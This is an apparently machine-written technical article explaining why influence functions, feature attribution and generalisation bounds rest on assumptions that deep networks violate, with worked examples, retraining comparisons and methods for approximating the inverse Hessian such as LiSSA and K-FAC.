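# Why influence functions, feature attribution and generalisation bounds are hard to apply to deep networks

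## What the three tools compute, and what they assume

Influence functions, feature attribution and generalisation bounds are statistical tools for examining a model that has learned from data. An influence function estimates how a prediction would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. Feature attribution divides a prediction among the parts of the input, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence. A generalisation bound gives an upper limit on the error a model will make on new data. All three come from work on much simpler objects, such as regressions on a few dozen data points or bargaining games between a few players. Researchers now apply them to deep networks, which compute their output through many layers and can have billions of adjustable parameters. These networks violate at least one assumption behind each tool.

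### Parameters, loss and curvature

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and θ is the full list of them. A straight-line fit has two, a slope and an intercept. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model does on one example z, an input paired with its correct answer. The training loss is the average of L over the n training examples, and training adjusts θ to make this average small.

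The gradient, written ∇L, gives the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter increases, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent, the family of procedures used to train nearly all deep networks, takes many such steps. It computes each one from a small random batch of examples, because using the full dataset for every step would take too much computation. The final parameters can depend on the random starting values, the order of the batches and when the engineer stops training.

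The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, with one row and one column per parameter, and it describes the loss's curvature. Along a direction of high curvature, a small move in the parameters raises the loss steeply, so the training data tightly constrain the parameters in that direction. The parameters can move a little along a direction of zero curvature with almost no increase in loss. The inverse of the Hessian therefore converts a push on the parameters into the distance they move.

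A strictly convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so a straight line between any two points on its surface runs above the surface. A bowl has at most one lowest point, so every training run that reaches it ends in the same place. Least-squares regression has this shape as long as the examples outnumber the parameters and no input duplicates others. A deep network's loss does not have this shape, and many networks also have more parameters than training examples. For example, if a model with two parameters outputs a + b, and the correct answer for its only training example is 3, then a = 1, b = 2 fits perfectly, and so does every other pair that sums to 3. The loss is flat along that line of solutions, so its Hessian has no inverse.

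### Influence functions

The influence of a training example z on the loss at a test example t is minus the test gradient, times the inverse Hessian, times the training gradient:

influence of z on t = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

All the derivatives are taken at the trained parameters. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) starts its derivation by giving z a small extra weight ε in the training loss. The gradient of the reweighted loss is zero at the new optimum. The derivation expands that gradient around the old optimum, where the gradient of the original loss is also zero, and keeps only the terms proportional to ε. This gives a parameter change of −H⁻¹∇L(z) per unit of extra weight, and the dot product of that change with the test gradient gives the change in test loss. Each example has weight 1/n in the average, so deleting z corresponds to ε = −1/n.

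For example, if the training data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, a model could have a single parameter θ, its guess for all of them, with loss ½(θ − z)² on each example z. The average training loss is lowest when θ is the mean, 4. For the example 10, the gradient is 4 − 10 = −6 and the Hessian is 1, so giving that example more weight increases θ at a rate of 6 per unit of weight. Deleting it changes its weight by −¼, so the formula predicts that θ will shift by −1.5, to 2.5, but retraining on 1, 2 and 3 gives 2.

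The influence function predicts the right direction, but its estimate of the shift is a quarter too small. It divides the pull of 6 by n, here four, even though only three examples remain once the 10 is removed. The true shift is 6 divided by n − 1. In the derivation, the exact movement is 6ε/(1 + ε), and the first-order formula keeps only 6ε. For a mean, the predicted shift is always (n − 1)/n of the true one, which is 75% with four examples, 99% with a hundred and 99.9% with a thousand.

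The full formula also approximates the test loss with a straight line, which adds another error. Suppose the test value is 3. At θ = 4, the loss is ½ and its gradient is 1, so the formula gives a change of −1.5 for deleting the 10. That would bring the loss to −1, but a squared error cannot be negative. Retraining without the 10 moves θ to 2, which is as far from 3 as 4 is, so the loss stays at ½. This error also shrinks with more data, because deleting one point then hardly moves θ.

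*Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977) showed that the exact effect of deleting an example from a linear regression is the first-order estimate divided by 1 − v. Here v is the example's leverage, which measures how strongly the fitted value at that example depends on the example itself. For a mean, v is 1/n, which gives the correction above. In a regression with p parameters, the leverages add up to p and average p/n, so more data reduce the first-order error only if the number of examples grows faster than the number of parameters. When p equals n, every leverage is 1 and the correction divides by zero. Cook warned of this case, in which the data left after a deletion no longer determine the estimate.

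Cook wanted analysts to find the observations that most affected a regression's estimates, and an outlier need not be one of them. In a widely used dataset on employment from 1947 to 1962, the year that fitted worst relative to its expected scatter was 1956, but the year whose removal changed the estimates most was 1951. Robust statistics had already developed a similar tool for a different purpose. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied the influence curve, which is essentially the first derivative of an estimator with respect to the distribution of the data, to describe how an estimator responds to small departures from a model. Cook (1986), however, thought that the influence curve, which relies on the true underlying distribution, "may be more of a hindrance than a help" in diagnosing the effect of individual cases.

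Koh and Liang brought influence functions to neural networks. Most of the earlier studies they cite used tiny datasets, and one had 24 examples and 10 parameters. They state that their formula requires the parameters to minimise the training loss, and that loss to be twice differentiable and strictly convex. They also argue that the scores stay useful when these conditions fail, but later tests on deep networks weakened that claim considerably.

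### Feature attribution

An attribution assigns each of the k features of an input x a score φ, such that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on x and its output on a baseline x′:

f(x) − f(x′) = φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₖ

The output f might be the score that an image classifier gives to the label "dog". *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, proposes a black image as the baseline for image networks and a vector of zeros in place of each word for text models. It calls the equation completeness. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced the popular SHAP method, has a closely related condition called local accuracy, with a constant in place of f(x′). Completeness gives the scores the same unit as the output, so a score of 0.3 accounts for a change of 0.3 in the output. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations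 of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) bases any interpretation of the scores' size and sign on completeness.

For a linear model, the obvious split gives each feature its coefficient times its distance from the baseline. Once features interact, a single equation cannot determine k unknown scores. For example, if a model outputs 1 when two features are both present and 0 otherwise, removing either feature lowers the output by 1. Crediting each feature with the full drop would make the scores sum to 2, when they should sum to 1. Scores of 1 and 0 satisfy the equation, and so do scores of 0.5 each.

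Game theorists studied this problem first. Lloyd Shapley's *A value for n-person games* (1953, online 2009) shows that three axioms determine a unique value for each player's position in a cooperative game. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) gives a version that is easier to calculate with, in which the players arrive in random order and each receives, on average, what their arrival adds to the winnings of those already there. One of his examples is a market in gloves, where a pair sells for a dollar and an odd glove is worthless. If one person owns a left glove and another owns a right, whoever arrives second adds the dollar, so each person's value is 50 cents. If two people each own a right glove and only one person owns a left, the left glove's owner adds a dollar unless they arrive first. Their value is therefore about 67 cents, and each of the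 others' is about 17 cents.

To apply the idea to a model, the analyst treats features as players and the output as the winnings. In the glove example, every possible group of owners has a price, but a network has no output for a subset of features because it needs a value in every input position. The analyst therefore has to fill in values for the missing features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the choice of these values as often the most consequential one in a Shapley-based attribution. Two common methods are to draw them from a reference distribution or from their distribution given the remaining features, and the two agree in general only when the features are statistically independent.

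### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound has this form: with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + complexity term

The true error is the rate of mistakes on fresh data. The probability is over random draws of the training set, so with δ = 0.05 the bound fails for at most one training set in twenty. The complexity term grows with the variety of models that training could have chosen and shrinks as n grows.

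If a classifier is fixed in advance, the variety of possible classifiers does not matter, because its error rate on a random sample approaches its true error rate as the sample grows, just as the share of heads settles down over many coin tosses. But training picks the classifier after seeing the sample, and favours one that happens to do well on it. A guarantee for the chosen classifier must therefore hold for all the candidates at once.

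Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, proved such a guarantee. They had it in draft by July 1966 and announced it in 1968. Their theorem concerns a class of events, and for a classifier the relevant event is that it makes a mistake. What matters is the growth function m(r), the largest number of different patterns that the class can produce on r examples. For n independent examples, the probability that any event's frequency in the sample differs from its true probability by more than ε is at most 4·m(2n)·exp(−ε²n/8), provided that n is at least 2/ε². Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the complexity term:

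√( (8/n) · ln( 4·m(2n)/δ ) )

Vapnik and Chervonenkis also proved that the growth function either equals 2 to the power r for every r, meaning that some sample of each size allows every possible pattern, or stays below a polynomial in r. Rules that split a line at a single threshold produce only r + 1 patterns, so with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05 the complexity term is about 0.11. Their example of a class whose growth function equals 2 to the power r is the class of all open sets on an interval. For this class the term never falls below 3.3, however many examples one collects, so the bound is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

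The theorem holds for any distribution, as long as the examples are drawn independently from it and the new data come from it too.

### Where a deep network departs from the assumptions

The influence formula assumes strict convexity, which makes the Hessian invertible and the optimum unique. It also assumes that training has reached that optimum, so that the gradient of the training loss is zero and the derivation can drop a term. Deep networks commonly violate both assumptions. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) point out in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that a network with more parameters than examples has several global optima, and that the one it reaches depends heavily on the details of training. They add that engineers often stop before any optimum, to save computing time or prevent overfitting. Feature attribution and generalisation bounds do not require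 an optimum, and their problems concern the input and the data instead.

| Tool | What it assumes | What a deep network does instead | Step that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | One optimum, with an invertible Hessian | It has many optima, and the starting point and batch order help decide which one training reaches | Inverting the Hessian; equating the estimate with retraining from scratch |
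| Influence function | Training runs to convergence | Training often stops early, with a gradient that is not zero | Dropping the gradient of the training loss from the derivation |
| Feature attribution | Each feature is separately removable | It needs a value in every position, and neighbouring pixels or words depend on one another | Evaluating the model on a partial input |
| Generalisation bound | The model class is small relative to the data | It often has more parameters than examples and can produce an enormous number of patterns | Keeping the complexity term below 1 |
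| Generalisation bound | Training and new data are independent samples from one distribution | It often trains on web data full of copies and near-copies, and then meets inputs from other sources | Treating n examples as n independent draws; carrying the guarantee over to new data |

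## What an influence score predicts in a network without a unique optimum

Most deep networks have no unique optimum, and training often stops before it reaches any optimum. The influence formula still gives a number for these networks, and researchers have spent several years working out what that number describes.

### Where the derivation uses convexity and convergence

Let J(θ) be the training loss and θ̂ the trained parameters. Adding weight ε to example z changes the loss to J(θ) + εL(z, θ), and θ(ε) is the point that minimises this new loss. The derivation needs strict convexity at this step, because otherwise the new loss can have several minima and θ(ε) is not uniquely defined.

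The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Write Δ for the movement θ(ε) − θ̂. Expanding both gradients around θ̂ to first order gives

∇J(θ̂) + HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) + ε∇²L(z, θ̂)Δ ≈ 0

If training has converged, the term ∇J(θ̂) is zero. The last term multiplies ε by Δ, which itself shrinks with ε, so the derivation drops it. (In the earlier example of the mean, this is what turned 6ε/(1 + ε) into 6ε.) That leaves HΔ ≈ −ε∇L(z, θ̂), and solving for Δ takes an inverse Hessian:

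Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

Convexity also matters here because a Hessian with a direction of zero curvature has no inverse. Strict convexity almost rules out such directions, but x⁴ is strictly convex and still has zero curvature at its minimum. Many papers therefore assume strong convexity, which excludes that case too.

Now suppose the engineer stopped training early, leaving a gradient ∇J(θ̂) = g. The same algebra gives Δ ≈ −H⁻¹(g + ε∇L(z, θ̂)). The term −H⁻¹g does not depend on z and is how far the parameters would move if training continued. Deleting one of 60,000 images sets ε to about −0.000017, so even a small g can outweigh the effect of the deletion.

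The formula does not require the loss to be convex everywhere. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) prove a local version for trained parameters where the gradient is zero and the Hessian is invertible. Each slightly reweighted loss then has exactly one zero-gradient point nearby, and the formula gives its position to first order. If some directions have zero curvature, one can hold the parameters fixed along them and apply the result to the rest. However, retraining is not guaranteed to end at that nearby point.

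### A model with a flat direction

In the earlier example, a one-parameter model guessed the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10. Suppose its guess is instead the sum of two parameters, a + b. Every pair that sums to the mean, 4, is optimal, and the Hessian has no inverse because all four of its entries are 1. The curvature is 2 in the direction that raises a and b equally, and 0 in the direction that raises one and lowers the other by the same amount.

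The usual repair is damping, which adds a small number λ to each diagonal entry of the Hessian. The example 10 has gradient −6 with respect to both parameters, and deleting it corresponds to ε = −¼. The damped formula then moves a and b by −1.5/(2 + λ) each, so the predicted change in the guess is

−3/(2 + λ)

With λ close to zero, the score is about −1.5, as in the one-parameter model. It is −1 with λ = 1 and −0.5 with λ = 4, while retraining without the 10 gives −2. The size of the score therefore depends partly on the analyst's choice of λ. In a larger model, the ranking of examples can also depend on λ, because damping shrinks movement most in the directions with the least curvature.

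So far every optimal pair gives the same guess, but suppose that on some test input the model outputs a alone. Gradient descent always changes a and b by equal amounts here, so a − b keeps its starting value. A run that starts at (0, 0) ends at (2, 2) and outputs 2 on this input. Continuing that run without the 10 leads to (1, 1), and the output falls by 1. A fresh run without the 10 that starts at (3, 0) ends at (2.5, −0.5), and the output is 0.5 higher than after the first run. The damped formula with a small λ predicts a fall of 0.75, which has the right sign for the continued run but the wrong sign for the fresh one.

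Weight decay, a common training penalty on the squared size of the parameters, removes the ambiguity in this model by making a = b the only optimum. It also adds curvature in the flat direction. A deep network's loss stays non-convex under weight decay, but influence scores should still work better with it.

### Tests against retraining

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested influence scores on networks of increasing size. They picked a test example, took the training examples with the highest influence scores, and removed them one at a time. After each removal, they continued training from the trained parameters and measured the change in the test loss. They computed the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and measured changes, which is 1 if both put the training examples in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated.

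Their smallest network had one hidden layer of five units and classified the 150 flowers of the Iris dataset, so they could compute the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Without weight decay, the Hessian was singular, as in the a + b model, so they had to add damping of 0.001. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

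On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.87 for a convolutional network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper one. Both figures are for the test image with the highest loss, in networks trained with weight decay. For the small network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images, and it fell sharply when Basu and colleagues removed training images with middling scores instead of those with the highest scores. Weight decay did not always help. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the correlation for an 18-layer ResNet was 0.42 with weight decay and 0.69 without it.

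Their last test used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images. For two randomly chosen test images, they removed each of the 50 top-scoring training images in turn and retrained for two epochs (passes through the data). The correlations were below 0.15. They then trained the original model for two more epochs with nothing removed, and the loss fell by 0.679 on one test image and rose by 0.066 on the other. These changes reflect the leftover gradient g from the derivation. Retraining could not isolate the effect of one image among 1.2 million, so the ImageNet result is weak evidence about whether the scores were right. Basu and colleagues suggested measuring the effect of removing groups instead.

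Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of depth or width, so the original trends may partly reflect chance. Their MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments did reproduce the steep drop for larger networks. They also question the use of rank correlation as the measure. In one comparison, it was about 0.85 both for a network whose predicted loss changes closely followed the true ones and for a network whose predictions were far off.

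### Five differences between a score and retraining

Bae and colleagues accept that influence scores match retraining poorly in deep networks, but argue that most of the mismatch is not an error. They split the mismatch into five components by changing one thing at a time, from full retraining to the computed score.

| Component | What changes | Why it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining starts from the trained parameters instead of the original initialisation | The loss has many optima |
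| Proximity gap | Retraining adds a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters | Damping has the same effect as such a penalty |
| Non-convergence gap | The objective treats the model's present predictions as the right answers | Training stopped before an optimum |
| Linearisation error | A first-order approximation replaces the retraining | Deleting an example is a finite change |
| Solver error | An approximate algorithm replaces the exact inverse Hessian | The exact one costs too much |

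They call the upper three "gaps" because each separates the answers to two different questions, and only the lower two "errors".

Applying the three gaps but neither error gives the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the set of parameters θ that minimises

(1/n) Σ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) + εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

where θˢ are the parameters at which training stopped, f(θ, xᵢ) is the model's output on training input xᵢ, and ε = −1/n for a deletion. The first term penalises changes to the outputs on the training data. It uses the Bregman divergence D, which is the gap between the loss at the new output and a straight-line extrapolation of the loss from the old one:

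D(y, yˢ) = ℓ(y) − ℓ(yˢ) − ∇ℓ(yˢ)·(y − yˢ)

Here ℓ is the loss as a function of the output. For squared error, D is half the squared distance between the outputs, so minimising it means training on the model's own predictions instead of the true answers. The term εL(z, θ) is negative for a deletion, so it favours a higher loss on z. The last term keeps the parameters near θˢ, and λ is the damping.

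The first term matters when training stops early. Suppose training of the a + b model stopped at a + b = 3.5. Retraining without the 10 would bring the sum to 2. This change of −1.5 combines +0.5 from finishing the training and −2 from the deletion. The PBRF starts from an objective for which 3.5 is already optimal, so further training contributes nothing to its result. With λ close to zero, it moves the sum to about 1.33. This change of −2.17 comes only from deleting the 10, but ordinary training without the 10 would never have stopped at 1.33.

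When the damped influence formula uses the Gauss-Newton Hessian, it is the first-order approximation of the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). The Gauss-Newton Hessian approximates the Hessian by keeping the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs and ignoring the curvature of the outputs with respect to the parameters. It has no negative eigenvalues when the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are, so any positive damping makes it invertible.

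Bae and colleagues measured the components by how far the outputs on the training data moved. In each setting they deleted 20 random examples, one at a time. For logistic regression all five were small. For the neural networks, the three gaps made up most of the mismatch, and linearisation and solver errors were at least ten times smaller in most cases. For a two-layer transformer language model that they trained for only ten epochs, the non-convergence gap was the largest. They also compared predicted and actual changes in test loss on MNIST, with these rank correlations:

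| Network | Retraining from the original initialisation | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 deletions, unrelated rankings often produce correlations as large as 0.45 in either direction. All of the values for the PBRF can be distinguished from zero, but none of those for the original initialisation can. The match with the PBRF is still far from perfect for LeNet, and weaker for VGG13 and ResNet-20 than for the multilayer perceptron.

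Basu and colleagues found that influence scores become less accurate as networks get deeper, but Bae and colleagues saw no strong relationship between depth and any of their five components. Basu and colleagues measured how well the scores ranked examples, while Bae and colleagues measured how far outputs moved and varied depth only in a multilayer perceptron on a tenth of MNIST.

They also disagree on whether continuing from the trained parameters can replace retraining from scratch. Basu and colleagues reported that both methods gave similar parameters and correlations. But in the table above, the two methods give quite different correlations for AlexNet, and Bae and colleagues count the warm-start gap among the main causes of the mismatch. Epifano and colleagues agree with Bae and colleagues for larger models. When they continued training a digit classifier after a deletion, its test loss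 fluctuated, which suggested to them that it had left its original minimum. Continuing from the trained parameters seems safe for a small model with weight decay, but nobody has shown that it works for large models.

### Whether the PBRF is what users want to know

Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is often the better target. If retraining changes a model mostly because it trains for longer, that change obscures the effect of any one example. Many applications also don't need an exact forecast of retraining, such as finding mislabelled data by flagging examples with a large influence on their own loss. The forum post *If influence functions are not approximating leave-one-out* cites Bae and colleagues' test on MNIST with 10% of the labels changed, in which flagging the 10% most suspicious examples found about 60% of the wrong labels, compared with 10% for random flagging.

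But the PBRF describes a model that has already learned from an example and then moves slightly to undo it. A commenter on *If influence functions are not approximating leave-one-out* objects that this is very different from never having seen the example. A reader of *Influence functions why what and how* asks why the proximal objective matters when the aim is to know what the model would be like without the example. The reply is that a change near the final model still carries information about how the model generalises, but doesn't reveal which data mattered at a turning point earlier in training. For instance, an example might have taught the network a useful feature early on that thousands of later examples then reinforced. Its final score could be close to zero, even if the network would have developed differently without it.

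Influence scores only need to rank examples usefully if the goal is to find wrong labels, because someone can check the flagged examples by hand. But paying data providers for their contribution, or showing that a model would have behaved differently without certain data, requires the counterfactual that the PBRF leaves out. The forum post describes the main practical use as "formulating hypotheses" about which changes to a dataset would change a model's behaviour, and reports no strong evidence that the scores reliably predict the result.

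Schioppa and colleagues find that the scores are predictive for only a limited number of training steps. In their analysis, a small change in the loss at one step alters the parameters, which alters the gradient at the next step, and so on. Each step of size η multiplies an existing difference along a direction with curvature h by 1 − ηh, so the difference grows if h is negative. The most negative eigenvalue in their ResNet was about −5. With a step size of 0.01, for example, a difference in that direction would grow by 5% per step, or about 130-fold in a hundred steps. They prove an upper bound on the divergence that is exponential in the sum of the step sizes. The divergence in their experiments was also exponential, so the first-order expansion fails after enough training.

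One experiment tested how well influence scores predict changes in loss as training continues, using BERT, a language model fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of sentences, and a ResNet that classified CIFAR-10 images. The experiment reduced the weight of each of 32 training examples in turn, continued training with the same batches in the same order, and tracked the loss on 16 test examples. For BERT, the correlation between scores and actual loss changes was high after a few steps, then fell quickly to around zero. The correlation for the ResNet was never as high and also declined. Differences in batch order or other random choices would probably make the models diverge faster.

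This may explain part of the disagreement over retraining. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Basu and colleagues continued training for 6% of the original steps, whereas Bae and colleagues continued for half the original number of epochs, which gave the parameters far longer to diverge.

Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence functions should not be judged against retraining from scratch and are suited to short interventions. To correct a wrong prediction, they took the 50 training examples that most supported it, relabelled them with the test example's correct label, and fine-tuned for at most 50 steps. For BERT, this clearly worked better than relabelling random examples that had the predicted label. For the ResNet, it raised the success rate by only 2% and took 6% fewer steps. Most of the relabelled examples had originally been correct, so the experiment shows that the scores identify examples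 that can be used to change a prediction, not that those examples were at fault.

### Removing groups instead of single examples

Many evaluations now use the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which comes from *TRAK* (2023), instead of single deletions. As *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) describes, the evaluator draws M random subsets, each containing a fixed fraction α of the training data, and trains a model on each subset R times with different random seeds. For a given test example, the actual result for a subset is the model's output averaged over the seeds, and the predicted result is the sum of the attribution scores of the examples in the subset. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual results across the subsets, averaged over many test examples. It takes M × R training runs, so the 100 subsets used in the 2024 paper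 would need 500 runs with five seeds per subset.

Random subsets give a steadier target because they differ by far more than one example. Suppose each of n training examples shifts the output by a typical amount τ, and these shifts add up. The outputs of models trained on random halves of the data then spread by about ½√n·τ. With 50,000 examples, this is around 112 times the effect of one example, while the noise from random seeds stays about the same. Averaging over five seeds cuts that noise by a factor of 2.2. *TRAK* gets lower scores when it evaluates on data with one model per subset than with five, because noise in the retrained models lowers the correlation however good the attribution is. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) derives a correction for this.

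A high LDS is weak evidence that any single example's score is accurate, because errors in individual scores can average out over half a dataset. LDS also tests only sums of scores, which cannot represent every joint effect, as *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out. Suppose a model needs one example from each of two interchangeable pairs. Of the six ways to keep two of the four examples, only four work. All four examples play the same role and deserve the same score, so the sum is the same whether or not the model gets what it needs. And because LDS is a rank correlation, it does not measure whether the predicted changes have the right size.

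Adding up scores lets an analyst find the group of k examples with the largest predicted effect by taking the k highest individual scores. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) lists additivity as a requirement for a good approximation for this reason. But actual effects don't always add up. If the data are 1, 2, 3, 10 and 10, removing one 10 lowers the mean by only 1.2, because the other 10 still raises it. Removing both lowers the mean by 3.2, which is more than the 2.4 predicted by adding the two individual effects.

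Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, keep the formula for the parameter shift but add the curvature of the test loss. If δ is the predicted shift from removing a group, their estimate of the change in test loss f is

∇fᵀδ + ½ δᵀH_f δ

where H_f is the Hessian of the test loss. The shift δ is a sum over the group's members, so the second term expands into a sum over pairs. A pair contributes a positive amount if its members push the test loss in similar ways. For classifiers, the term marks similar examples with the same label as redundant and similar examples with different labels as complementary.

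The new curvature term improves the estimate even for a single deletion. In the earlier example with a test value of 3, the ordinary formula gave an impossible change of −1.5 in the test loss. The curvature term adds ½ × 1.5² = 1.125, which brings the estimate to −0.375. The true change is 0, and the remaining error comes from the predicted shift, which is −1.5 instead of −2.

Heo and colleagues compared their estimates with the results of actually retraining after removing groups, on six combinations of datasets and models, from logistic regression to a nine-layer ResNet. Their estimates ranked the groups substantially better than summed influence did in all six. They also used their method to choose fine-tuning data for the language model Llama-3.1-8B, where it beat earlier selection methods on five of seven tasks. In the same setting, choosing the examples with the highest ordinary influence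 did worse than choosing at random.

A group whose influence scores add up to zero may consist of examples that hardly matter, or of influential ones whose effects cancel. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) found that summed influence had larger errors for groups whose members' scores varied more. They split each group into two clusters and fitted a separate weight to each cluster's contribution, taking into account the curvature of the removed examples' losses. They measured accuracy with R², which, unlike rank correlation, penalises predictions of the wrong size. Compared with fitting one weight to the whole group, this raised the median R² from 0.891 to 0.945 for logistic regression on images of dogs and fish with 30% of the data removed, and from 0.965 to 0.975 for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 1% removed.

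However, Choi and colleagues measured these gains against the PBRF, not against retraining. They show that the scores can closely approximate the PBRF even for sizeable groups, but not how far the PBRF is from a model trained without the group. Bae and colleagues found that the warm-start gap grows as more examples are removed, so for large groups that distance may well be a bigger problem than the error in approximating the PBRF.

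## Approximating the inverse Hessian of a large network

A network with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries. At 4 bytes each, they would fill 4 exabytes, or 4 billion gigabytes. Inverting the matrix by standard methods would take on the order of 10²⁷ operations. A single gradient takes only 4 gigabytes, but the influence formula needs one for every training example, and a million stored gradients would fill 4 petabytes.

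The analyst can handle the inverse Hessian and the training gradients separately. For a test example t, which papers on large models call a query, the analyst first solves for u = H⁻¹∇L(t). This vector doesn't depend on the training example z, whose score is the dot product −u·∇L(z). The analyst therefore needs the inverse once per query and the training gradients once per training example. Iterative solvers and factored curvature reduce the computation for the inverse, while filtering, batching and compression reduce it for scoring.

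### Iterative solvers

The product of the Hessian with a vector v is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters θ move along v. To approximate it, a program can compute the gradient at θ + δv and at θ − δv for a small δ, subtract the second from the first and divide by 2δ. This Hessian-vector product takes about as much computation as two gradients and never requires the full matrix. For the Gauss-Newton Hessian, *Revisiting Inverse Hessian Vector Products for Calculating Influence Functions* (Klochkov and Liu, 2024) uses three forward passes, which run the network from input to output, and one backward pass, which computes a gradient.

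An iterative solver starts with a guess for u, uses a Hessian-vector product to see how far Hu is from the query gradient q, and corrects the guess. Conjugate gradient chooses each new direction so that moving along it doesn't undo earlier progress. It relies on accurate products, so each step passes over the whole training set. According to Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, this is why few people use it to compute influence in neural networks. Koh and Liang used LiSSA (linear time stochastic second-order algorithm), which estimates each product from a small random batch. Up to a rescaling, one step is

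new u = u − η[(H̃ + λ)u − q]

where H̃ is the Hessian on the batch, λ is the damping and η is the step size.

For example, suppose one direction has curvature 2, the query gradient along it is 6 and there is no damping. The answer is then 6/2 = 3. Starting from zero with η = 0.25, the solver's first three guesses are 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625, and each step halves the error. With η = 1.25, the guesses are 7.5, −3.75 and 13.1, and the solver diverges. In another direction with the same gradient but curvature 0.02, the answer is 300, and three steps at η = 0.25 reach only about 4.5.

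The steepest direction therefore limits the step size, so the flattest directions need the most steps. Stopping early leaves u too small along flat directions, much as extra damping would. More damping makes the solver converge faster, but to a different answer.

Basu and colleagues considered LiSSA unreliable for deep networks, but Klochkov and Liu argue that its settings can be calculated from the largest eigenvalue and the trace (the sum of the eigenvalues) of the Gauss-Newton Hessian. They set the step size η to 1 divided by the sum of the largest eigenvalue and the damping λ, and they use 2/(ηλ) steps. The number of examples in a batch should be at least about twice the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue. Some earlier implementations used a single example per batch, but Klochkov and Liu show that LiSSA can fail to converge on small batches even with a suitable step size. Sampling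 noise also leaves an error that more steps do not remove.

| Model | Parameters | Largest eigenvalue | Step size, at most | Batch, at least | Steps, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 270 | 0.003 | 100 images | 150 |
| OPT | 1.3 billion | 780 | 0.001 | 30 tokens | 500 |
| Llama-1 | 7 billion | 1,600 | 0.0005 | 50 tokens | 1,000 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 5,600 | 0.0002 | 200 tokens | 2,000 |

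The batch requirement is easy to meet for language models, because it is measured in tokens (words or word fragments) and a few paragraphs contain enough of them. Klochkov and Liu's code can handle 7-billion-parameter models on four A100 GPUs, but each query needs a separate run of at least a thousand steps.

These settings also assume a damping of 5, which Klochkov and Liu chose for illustration. They measured a mean curvature of about 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ for Llama-1, so the eigenvalues across its 7 billion directions add up to about 40,000, and at most 8,000 of those directions can have a curvature above 5. In the other directions, the damped inverse lies between 0.1 and 0.2, so the score there is close to a plain dot product of gradients. Grosse and colleagues set the damping in each layer to a tenth of that layer's mean curvature. With a single damping value for Llama-1, set to a tenth of its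 overall mean curvature, the 2/(ηλ) rule would require more than five billion steps.

### K-FAC and EK-FAC for one layer

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) replaces the Hessian with a structured matrix that takes little compute to invert. In a layer that multiplies a vector a of 4,096 inputs by a weight matrix W to produce 4,096 outputs, W has 1.7 × 10⁷ weights. Its block of the Gauss-Newton Hessian therefore has 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, which would take up about 1.1 petabytes.

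If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs, the gradient for the weight from input i to output k is aᵢgₖ. The curvature entry linking that weight to the one from input j to output l is the average over the data of

aᵢaⱼgₖgₗ

K-FAC assumes that the inputs to the layer are statistically independent of the gradients at its outputs. The average of aᵢaⱼgₖgₗ then equals the average of aᵢaⱼ times the average of gₖgₗ. Two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, A and S, hold all these averages. Together they have 3.4 × 10⁷ entries and take up 134 MB.

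The calculation has four steps:

1. Run training inputs through the network, draw each label at random from the model's own predicted probabilities, and compute g for that label.
2. Average aaᵀ over the data to get A, and ggᵀ to get S.
3. Invert A and S separately.
4. Arrange this layer's part of the query gradient as a matrix V, and compute S⁻¹VA⁻¹.

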